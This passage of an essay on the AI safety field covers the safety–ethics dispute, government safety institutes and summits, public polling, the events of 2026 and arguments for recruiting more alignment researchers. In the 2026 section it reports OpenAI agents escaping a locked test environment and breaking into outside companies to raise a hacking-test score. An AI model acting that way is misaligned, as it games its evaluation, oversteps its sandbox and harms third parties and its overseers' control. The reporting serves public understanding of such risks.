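Roytburg and Miller trace the split partly to what they call the Distraction Argument, which holds that fear of an unlikely catastrophe draws limited money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people. One such harm is wrongful arrest after a face-recognition system picks out the wrong person. Ahmed told Hendrix that politicians who spend their time on speculative risks put off problems for which researchers have already proposed testable solutions. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson pointed out in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current systems.

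The argument holds only if attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other. Silva and Oduro's figures show no sign of this at conferences, where ethics kept its share of papers while safety's share rose. Ethics might still have grown faster without safety research, and competition may be stronger for money and politicians' time, which are scarcer than space at a growing conference. A company may also cut a team just to save money, whatever its leaders think about extinction.

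The argument also assumes that the catastrophe is unlikely, and calling the subject a distraction does not show that it is. Work on extinction will seem like a distraction to someone who puts the chance at one in a million, but someone who puts it at 5%, like the median respondent in Grace's surveys, can reasonably say the same about many other causes.

Safety researchers complain in turn that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be morally important but often do not specify what an engineer should change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the Scoping Argument. It applies much more to some ethics research than to the rest. For example, a finding that a face-recognition system makes more errors for one group of people gives engineers a clear target.

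Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and attack the founding ideas. Their paper in the First Monday issue is about what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym Torres coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They regard these as one movement that aims to use technology to remake humanity and spread through space, and they link its goal of improving on the human species to eugenics. Torres belonged to the movement for ten years and worked on AI safety.

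Torres made two main charges in the conversation with Hendrix. The first is that the movement helped start the AGI race it now warns about. Hassabis and Shane Legg belonged to it before they founded DeepMind, Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get started and find funding, and Sam Altman has credited him with inspiring many people to work on AGI. The second is that "existential risk" hides a contested vision of the future. The term covers any failure to reach a technological utopia, and "humanity" includes whatever beings might replace people. On these definitions, *Homo sapiens* could die out without an existential catastrophe. Torres objects that a small, mostly white and male elite in Oxford and Silicon Valley designed this future for everyone else.

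The first charge may well be true of some of the founders, but it has no bearing on whether the machines are dangerous. If people who feared AGI helped to bring it closer, there is more reason to worry. The fear is also older than the movement, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical account, traces it to Wiener.

Torres's argument about definitions is stronger. Whether humanity has lost its prospects depends on what someone thinks those prospects should be, and Bostrom's early calculations gave enormous weight to people who might one day live in space. But people can object to extinction in the ordinary sense, which would kill everyone alive, without accepting any of this. Bengio and Hinton attributed their alarm to how capable AI systems had become, not to a hope of settling other planets. Torres accepts that many people at AI companies reject these ideas or have never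 thought about them. The critique is therefore stronger against the reasons some founders gave than against newcomers who came to the same worry for other reasons.

### Attempts at reconciliation

Attempts to end the quarrel began before most of the newcomers arrived. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, urged researchers on near-term and long-term AI to unite around a shared interest in making AI good for society. The 2019 ICLR safety workshop had a similar aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later recommended that both sides publish in the same places. Roytburg and Miller want shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also suggest that ethics researchers use interpretability to audit models for bias, and that safety researchers borrow methods for involving the public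 when deciding which values a model should follow.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI brings the AI safety and AI ethics communities together at an annual conference. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17, recruiting most participants through the association's 2026 meeting. Seventy-seven of those surveyed worked in more than one area, such as technical research and governance, but technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least. One interviewee said the conference's attempts to connect people "didn't quite work this year", and another thought safety still dominated because its groups "have money and presence".

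The survey found less disagreement about the dangers than the public quarrel would suggest. Technical, social and governance researchers gave broadly similar ratings of the severity of four risks. As a group, they rated human extinction and biased decisions as higher risks than the other two, and biased decisions as more imminent than extinction. People who attend a joint conference are probably more conciliatory than their colleagues, so opinion across both fields may be more divided.

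Practical obstacles may keep the fields apart even where researchers agree. Social researchers rely more on studies of people, which are slow and expensive. One participant had to drop such a study, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. The attitudes of supervisors and colleagues can also be an obstacle. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks and AGI planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A theorist avoided studies with people because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research.

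## How governments and the public became involved

Until 2023, governments took even less interest in the founding circle's concern than most machine-learning researchers did. In October 2016, after the White House symposia on AI, the Obama administration published a report concluding that long-term fears about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had strict rules for uses such as hiring and policing, but none for general-purpose models like GPT-3.

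Britain came closest to being an exception. The government wrote in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It did not set up an institution to deal with that risk for another two years.

### The pause letter and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, a news report from that month, noted that the letter also called for independent regulators to check that future systems were safe to deploy.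 Bengio and Russell signed, as did Musk, who started his own AI company that year. The number of signatories eventually passed 30,000, but no laboratory paused and no government made one do so.

British ministers had announced a taskforce on large AI models in mid-March, before the letter appeared. In April they gave it £100 million to build Britain's own AI capability and help public services use AI, as well as to make the technology safe. By the summer its purpose had changed. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a world summit on AI safety. He put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently called in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI".

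The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether intentional or not. They listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers, a subject the White House had set aside seven years earlier. The declaration committed its signatories to little beyond studying the risks and meeting again.

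### The British and American institutes

Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. It is part of the government's science department and, by its own account, was the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Many of its senior people came from the research field, including Krueger, Gal and Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist and now leads Resolution.

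Its main work is testing what AI models could help someone do. Companies give it access to their models, sometimes before release. One of its studies compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of the best closed models. It found that the latest open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use such results to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes available to everybody, but not to judge whether the models are aligned.

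The American government announced its own AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress gave it $10 million for 2024, about a tenth of the British taskforce's initial funding. Paul Christiano became its head of safety, and OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let it test new models. An executive order that President Biden had signed two days before the summit required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

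Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mandate gave more emphasis to helping American companies and assessing foreign models, though it still covered cybersecurity and biological weapons. The British institute kept working on alignment and launched its largest alignment programme that July.

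### The later summits and the safety report

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would refuse to release a model. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their safety institutes. The third, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The titles changed from safety to action to impact as the later hosts gave more of the programme to investment and development.

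The Bletchley summit's longest-lasting product may be the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of the evidence modelled loosely on the United Nations' climate reports. Its chair is Bengio, who told Canadian radio listeners in 2015 not to worry. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It treats loss of control over AI as one risk among many and reports that experts disagree about how likely it is. It recommends no policies, which probably made it easier for so many governments to agree to it.

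### Public money for alignment research

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but making it safe takes further research. The British institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund that research, with £15 million. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's call for proposals, lists Canada's AI safety institute, two other British public funders, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences among the original partners. Grants would typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also get computing power.

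The fund had grown to over £27 million by 20 February 2026, when the UK government announced at the summit in India that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. According to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, the first grants went to about 60 projects in eight countries, and a second round was due that summer. The AI Security Institute now also lists an Australian government department among the backers.

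The organisers wanted people who had never worked on alignment. They invited applications from disciplines ranging from computer science to cognitive science, and their research agenda included problems for economists, cryptographers and specialists in computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require. Complexity theory is relevant because it studies how a checker with little computing power can verify answers from more powerful systems. Such a checker can confirm answers it could never have found by itself, provided it can question two of these systems that try to expose each other's errors. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in this way before a human judge. It is not yet known whether a real debate would favour the honest side, and theorists can study this question without having a view on whether AI could cause human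 extinction.

Checking how many of the 60 teams had published on alignment before would show whether the invitation to new disciplines brought newcomers into the field. The sums are modest by the field's current standards. Coefficient Giving committed almost ten times as much to AI safety in 2025 alone, and the guaranteed part of its grant to Resolution is about three times the size of the whole first round. A government grant may still matter more to a university department, because it counts as ordinary research income and has none of the associations that made academics suspicious of effective altruist donors.

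In 2024 a second British programme, Safeguarded AI, received £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs risky research. It aims to have a checking program approve an AI system's actions only if it can verify them against a mathematical model of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification (the mathematical checking of software), category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) and how such systems would fit into society. Of all publicly funded work, this comes closest to the kind of assurance Yudkowsky wanted in 2013. It also faces Karnofsky's old objection, because a proof of safety may not hold in practice if the model of the world is wrong.

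These programmes bring the state close to the companies whose products it hopes to make safe. OpenAI and Anthropic pay into the Alignment Project, whereas METR takes no money from AI companies. The institute runs the fund, which somewhat limits donors' influence, but a donor can decline to pay for the next round. Matt Clifford, who had chaired ARIA since it began and helped prepare the Bletchley summit, stepped down in September 2026 because of a new role at Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he did so days after the head of a parliamentary committee raised a possible conflict of interest.

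Other countries have smaller or broader schemes. In early 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, with part of the money coming from Open Philanthropy, the field's main private donor. Canada founded its AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The European Union has mostly funded safety research as part of "trustworthy AI", for example through ELSA, a network of universities and companies working on safe and secure AI. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds AI models and does safety research. In 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control.

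### Research, testing and rules

Funding alignment research, testing models, and having the power to stop their release are separate forms of government involvement, and the four largest players had different combinations of them by late 2026.

| | Pays for research | Tests models | Makes binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Alignment Project, ARIA | AI Security Institute, by agreement with companies | no law specific to advanced models |
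| United States | National Science Foundation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by agreement | no federal AI law; laws in several states |
| European Union | research networks such as ELSA | the EU's AI Office can demand access | AI Act |
| China | state-backed laboratories | security assessments of public services | rules on generative AI since 2023 |

The European Union's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, but the EU now has the most detailed ones. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice that explains how to comply lists loss of control as one of these risks. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. China requires providers to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Those assessments originally dealt mainly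 with illegal and politically sensitive content, so China's strict licensing does not necessarily include strict checks for misalignment.

The United States has no AI statute, but its government can still intervene. In June 2026 it restricted Fable, a model that Anthropic had just released, and by early July it had lifted the restrictions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. In October six AI companies signed an accord with the White House.

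### What the public thought

Most of the useful polls are American. For years, the Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Date | Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Pew | AI in daily life | 38% more concerned than excited |
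| August 2023 | Pew | the same | 52% |
| June 2025 | Pew | the same | 50% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | concern that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% agreed |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said only once it is proved safe and controllable, or never |
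| March 2026 | NBC News | general opinion of AI | 26% positive |

Public concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points in the eight months after ChatGPT came out, then hardly changed for two years. Poll questions about the end of humanity may have inflated the level of concern people reported, as in Grace's surveys. The Future of Life Institute's poll deserves extra caution because the organisation was campaigning on the same subject.

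By 2026 people had become more negative about AI in general. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) pointed out that AI was less popular in the NBC poll than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Several company heads told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. In August Fortune (2026) reported a Gallup finding that nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up sharply in a year. Pew found that most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. None of these questions separates fear of uncontrolled machines from worry about jobs or dislike of the companies.

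People also protested against data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, according to a count quoted by Fortune (2026). The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both welcomed the industry, but over the summer they moved to pause or restrict new centres. People who object to data centres because of noise or the effect on electricity bills may never have heard of alignment.

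The first big public appeal to directly address the founders' concern was the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The pause letter had asked for six months, but the proposed ban had no end date and would not be lifted without public support. More than 100,000 people eventually signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

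### The events of 2026

The group Stop the AI Race organised its first march through San Francisco on 21 March 2026. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported that dozens of people took part. The marchers wanted each company head to promise to pause the development of the most advanced AI if all the others made the same promise. In their invitation to the next march, the organisers wrote that Hassabis had said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been their main demand at a protest outside Google DeepMind the previous September. They did not show that the protest had influenced him. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported that hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July.

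Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused its training. This was reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described, but here the agents' shortcut harmed other companies. PBS (2026) reported that Anthropic also announced an incident, and that the two companies' announcements came about a week apart.

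The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later about 1,400. OpenAI also backed it as a company, writing in a statement that AI might some day advance so quickly that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

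Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained new models at Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". In a Wall Street Journal interview carried by To Vima, he said things could be out of control by the end of the following year. He thought no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that his post had over 115 million views. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) noted that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, publicly agreed with him. Dozens of politicians called for new rules.

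Four days later, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis said they agreed. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), all four of the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Amodei promised that Anthropic, without waiting for anyone else, would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops so that they could watch its safety work continuously. Altman said OpenAI would follow. The rest of the plan needed governments, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought countries could most easily agree to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected agreement on testing models before release to be harder, and agreement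 on a speed limit for systems that improve themselves to be hardest. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and the Pentagon rejected the warnings of extinction, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that by 16 September the technology industry was openly divided over a coordinated slowdown. Thompson had already complained that the heads of AI companies kept asking the world to make them slow down while they sped up.

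Their conduct that autumn gives him some support. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks, although *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported concerns that its misbehaviour would be harder to monitor. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. The day before, the Center for AI Safety published a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking that attracted over 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But one would expect the same conduct from sincere people in a race. Each may want everyone to slow down and still believe that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a rival. OpenAI did give something up by postponing its own sale of shares beyond 2026 while continuing its safety work.

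The surge of attention did not immediately lead to large protests. Five days after the company heads' appeal, about two dozen people came to a Stop the AI Race rally in San Francisco, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The rally was on a Thursday morning, when fewer people are free than on a Saturday, the day of the July march.

On 12 November Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that they relied on California's law against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Few defendants have spent years telling the public that their product might be catastrophic. Public Citizen had responded to Coxon's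 resignation in September with a statement titled *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*.

Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's announcement, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact's subject is close to that of the 2023 Bletchley declaration, but its provisions on disclosure and independent checks would place greater demands on companies. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so the proposal leaves companies' legal duties unchanged for now.

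### What brought governments in

The release of more capable AI products best explains the timing of government and public involvement in 2023. People in the field had warned of uncontrollable machines for years without governments holding a summit, and no AI system had yet done anything on the scale of the 2026 break-ins. Public concern rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and British ministers announced their taskforce before the pause letter was published.

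Advocates probably did not create governments' interest in AI in 2023, but they had a good deal of influence over its direction. A prime minister impressed by ChatGPT might have thought only about jobs, or about getting a British version, which was much of the taskforce's original purpose. The turn towards catastrophic risk came between April and June 2023. No model clearly stronger than GPT-4 came out in those weeks, but Hinton left Google and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction. The field also had experts ready to advise governments and staff the new institutes. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices.

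The American and British governments retreated from AI safety in 2025, even though models were far more capable than at the time of the Bletchley summit, advocates had more money, and public concern was steady. American policy changed because voters had elected a government that cared more about beating China and had little patience with regulation. Britain, which wanted American investment, moved in the same direction.

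Incidents played a clearer part in 2026. On 3 September, the main sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Altman's change of tone followed OpenAI's breach. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who broke the story of Coxon's resignation, told OPB that the resignation came on top of several such hacks, and that Coxon was also leaving the industry and making very severe claims.

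But several important steps came before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. California and New York had passed their laws on advanced AI in 2025, and the federal government restricted Fable in June. Ghaffary and Curran reported in *Global capitalism bets it all on AI future, alarming voters* that Anthropic suggested the same month, days after filing to go public, that the world might benefit from a slowdown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Even the staff letter, published a week after the disclosure, gave a different reason for alarm, which was that companies were close to automating AI research. The break-ins seem to have made an existing worry harder to dismiss.

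Coxon's warning contained little that Hinton and Bengio had not said before, but his giving up shares in a company about to be worth more than a trillion dollars was evidence that he meant it. Fortune also offered a less flattering explanation of why the warning spread, the "availability cascade" described by the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible to each new person because so many others are repeating it. If so, attention should fade once people stop talking. It had not faded by the end of November, when Burnham made his proposal, though less than three months had passed.

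Campaigners hope that public attention can move governments. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise people over AI risk, cites *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary on climate change. Both made many people care about a distant danger, but two successful films don't show how many other campaigns had no effect. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, candidates who backed AI regulation did well, according to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for more safety measures. That result cannot show how many voters feared losing control of AI, because candidates who promise to regulate the industry also appeal to people who want to keep a data centre out of their town.

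## The case for recruiting many more researchers

In a 2023 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that almost nobody was working on the problem, though he had once assumed that plenty of people were. He accepted a count of about 300 alignment researchers and guessed that at least 100,000 people worldwide worked on AI and machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven people, in a company of about 400. He wanted the world's best machine-learning researchers to work on alignment, in projects costing billions.

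Arguments for a much larger field usually need four premises:

- Misaligned AI could do catastrophic harm.
- Few people are working to prevent it.
- More people would make progress faster.
- The progress would come before the dangerous systems do.

Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) cover the first three in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They argue that AI systems with long-term goals may seek power and could disempower humanity, that people might build such systems without enough safeguards, and that work on the problem is "tractable and neglected". None of their five main claims is about whether new recruits would be ready in time.

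### What has changed since 2023

The growth of the field has no bearing on how serious the problem is. The case for recruiting many more researchers also doesn't depend on a high estimate of the danger. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies on only a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology they can't be confident of surviving. Most of the researchers in Grace's surveys would accept something like that.

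It is now much less clear that few people work on the problem. An older 80,000 Hours profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, counted about 300 people and $50 million of spending in 2020. A later profile, quoted in *What do I mean by AI Safety*, estimated that a few thousand people were working on the most important risks from AGI. 80,000 Hours still considers the problem neglected, because the Nature Conservancy alone employs 3,000 to 4,000 people and the World Health Organization more than 8,000. A reader of the argument about the 1% chance disagreed, pointing out that the big AI companies take the risk very seriously.

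Aschenbrenner's ratio of about 300 to 1 is rough, since he started from the 30,000 people who attended one conference in 2021 and guessed the rest. Counting only people committed to reducing existential risk, the ratio has probably not improved much, because capabilities research has grown too, by 30% to 40% a year according to one of McAleese's readers. Counting papers gives a much lower ratio, with one safety paper for every 11 others at the big conferences of 2026. Researchers who share the founders' concern are therefore still few, but it is hard to say the same of everyone who publishes on misalignment.

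Aschenbrenner gave two reasons to think more people would help. First, alignment had become a machine-learning problem on which researchers could run experiments. He was excited by a method for detecting whether a model's answers are honest without relying on people to label them, which matters if supervisors cannot tell which answers are true. Second, nobody had tried very hard. He wrote that the effort put into alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the failure to solve alignment was hardly evidence that it was unsolvable.

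His example of the problem was an imaginary GPT-7 that helps to run a business. It proposes a long series of actions and a large amount of code, and the owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any laws. Training on human judgements stops working because nobody can follow the plan well enough to judge it. The same model might also design a stranger and more powerful successor and supply a method for keeping it safe, and somebody would have to decide whether to trust that method.

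Several readers thought Aschenbrenner was too hopeful. One argued that people, companies and countries are not aligned with each other, so no AI system could be aligned with all of them. This is a good objection to aligning AI with humanity as a whole, but Aschenbrenner was asking only for a system that reliably does what its operator tells it to do. Others think alignment is turning out easier than the founders feared, because companies can learn from a misaligned model as engineers learn from a fallen bridge, and present levels of investment seem to be working. Recruiting more researchers helps most if the problem is hard but more effort can solve it, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner believed. It helps little if the problem is impossible or if the existing staff will solve it anyway.

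### A simple model

Suppose that the speed of progress depends on the logarithm of the number of effective researchers, because people take up the most promising projects first and later arrivals find less to add. Going from *N*₀ researchers to *N*₁ then adds

log₂(*N*₁ / *N*₀)

doublings, and every doubling is worth the same. McAleese's total for 2025 was 1,100 FTEs, technical and non-technical. The table shows what another 1,100 would add under different assumptions.

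| Assumption | Effective researchers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All of the newcomers' work bears on the problem | 1,100 → 2,200 | 1 doubling |
| A fifth of the newcomers' work does | 1,100 → 1,320 | 0.26 |
| The same, and each newcomer takes up half a day a week of an existing researcher's time | 1,100 → 1,210 | 0.14 |
| The same, but a full day a week | 1,100 → 1,100 | none |
| A fifth of everyone's work bears on the problem, old and new | 220 → 440 | 1 doubling |

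Irrelevant work by newcomers can reduce the gain but can't eliminate it. The gain disappears only if newcomers take time away from existing researchers, and with these numbers a fifth of their time is enough.

The last row is surprising. Newcomers who mostly work on the wrong things add little to a field that works on the right things, but if the existing researchers are no better, the newcomers still double the amount of useful work. The LessWrong post on product alignment guessed that only a few dozen people worked on the main questions about superintelligence. If 50 of the 1,100 existing researchers do, and a fifth of the work of 1,100 newcomers is relevant, the effective number of researchers goes from 50 to 270, a gain of 2.4 doublings. People with a low opinion of current research therefore have more reason to recruit, provided they can find newcomers who would do better.

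The logarithm also means that early recruits add more than later ones. One extra person in a field of 400, McAleese's total for 2022, adds 2.75 times as much as one in a field of 1,100. This ratio overstates the decline somewhat, since his 2022 list was probably too short.

The model leaves out computing power, which experiments need in addition to people. If the two matter equally and only the number of people doubles, the gain is half a doubling. The model also assumes that all researchers are interchangeable and leaves out any help that their work gives to capabilities research. It doesn't include dates or estimate how much safer the world would be after one more doubling, so someone could accept every number in the table and still think that recruitment would achieve nothing.

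### Apollo and the climate

McAleese compared the field with earlier technical projects, using figures he found with ChatGPT. They ranged from the law of gravitation, with one person, to the Apollo programme, with about 400,000. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major problem. A reader preferred to compare AI safety with climate change. Britain had an estimated 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in 2023, and renewable energy employed 16.2 million people worldwide.

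If technical safety research had always grown at about the rate McAleese found, the people in the field would have put in roughly 3,000 person-years in total by 2025. Apollo's workforce did that much work in under three days. But most of Apollo's workers manufactured, tested and operated equipment, and they knew that success meant landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back. Alignment researchers do not agree on what a solution would look like, and adding more people is less useful for settling that than for building a rocket.

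Climate employment is an even looser comparison. Green jobs include installing solar panels, and the AI equivalent would include every engineer who makes a chatbot follow instructions or protects a company's models from theft. Renewable energy figures show how many people a society will employ once it has decided what to build. Counts of climate scientists would be a fairer match for McAleese's technical list.

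*How hard a problem is alignment* compares AI safety with past projects by person-years of effort. It judges AI safety harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than Apollo, guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. If every person-year counts equally and the field keeps growing by 25% a year, the remaining work would take roughly seven to ten more years. At 50% a year, it would take five to seven. Much faster growth saves only two or three years because a small field takes time to become large. The guess of 10% to 20% is the weakest number in this calculation, since nobody can say how much of an unsolved problem has been solved.

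The reader who raised climate change also argued that having too few people on the problem is much worse than having too many. This is right if the only downsides of surplus researchers are their salaries and disappointing careers, but less obviously so if they also take up good researchers' time.

### Too few mentors

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior people to supervise newcomers, even where they had money. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse. Employers therefore look for people who can already work alone, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust because they cannot risk a bad hire. A few large organisations could have taken on more people but were held back by internal limits on headcount.

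A shortage of mentors limits how fast the field can grow, but not how large it can become. If one researcher in ten can supervise and takes on three newcomers a year, the field can grow by 30% a year, somewhat faster than McAleese's trend for technical work. Some of the newcomers later become mentors themselves, which MATS Research says should be the aim of training programmes. MATS has an interest in saying so, because it runs such a programme and asked for donations in the same post. But employers also told it that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can do independent research, a finding that doesn't help MATS raise money for its own twelve-week fellowships.

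Aschenbrenner's proposal largely avoids the shortage of mentors, which is mainly an obstacle to recruiting thousands of beginners. A professor who has supervised doctoral students for ten years needs little mentoring and can bring students along.

Grantmakers and people with government experience are scarce too. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of the money can't be spent until a tiny number of qualified advisers find and check projects. For government work, the employers MATS Research spoke to wanted people who knew how agencies and legislatures operate, and thought people could learn this only by working in one. A funder who accepted all this would still recruit, but would spend less of the money on places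 for junior researchers.

### Dilution

Some evidence supports the worry about dilution, that a fast-growing field will lose sight of its founding problem. Most new safety papers at the big conferences come from outside the dedicated organisations, and few deal with scheming or control. In the model, this is harmless as long as established researchers carry on as before, since papers on making chatbots polite do not stop anyone from studying deception. It does damage if reviewers and funders adopt the newcomers' priorities and established researchers move to easier subjects as a result. In the table's example, doubling the field brings no gain once established researchers have moved a fifth of their effort to those subjects.

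Some people suspect that the founding circle stayed small on purpose. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* reports that Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks the circle's members deliberately worked only with people who saw things as they did and avoided letting in too many "dumb" people. The post's author had not experienced this and was undecided.

Keeping outsiders away has its own cost, which a theorem by the social scientist Scott Page makes exact. When a group averages its members' estimates,

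(error of the average)² = average of (each member's error)² − variance of the estimates.

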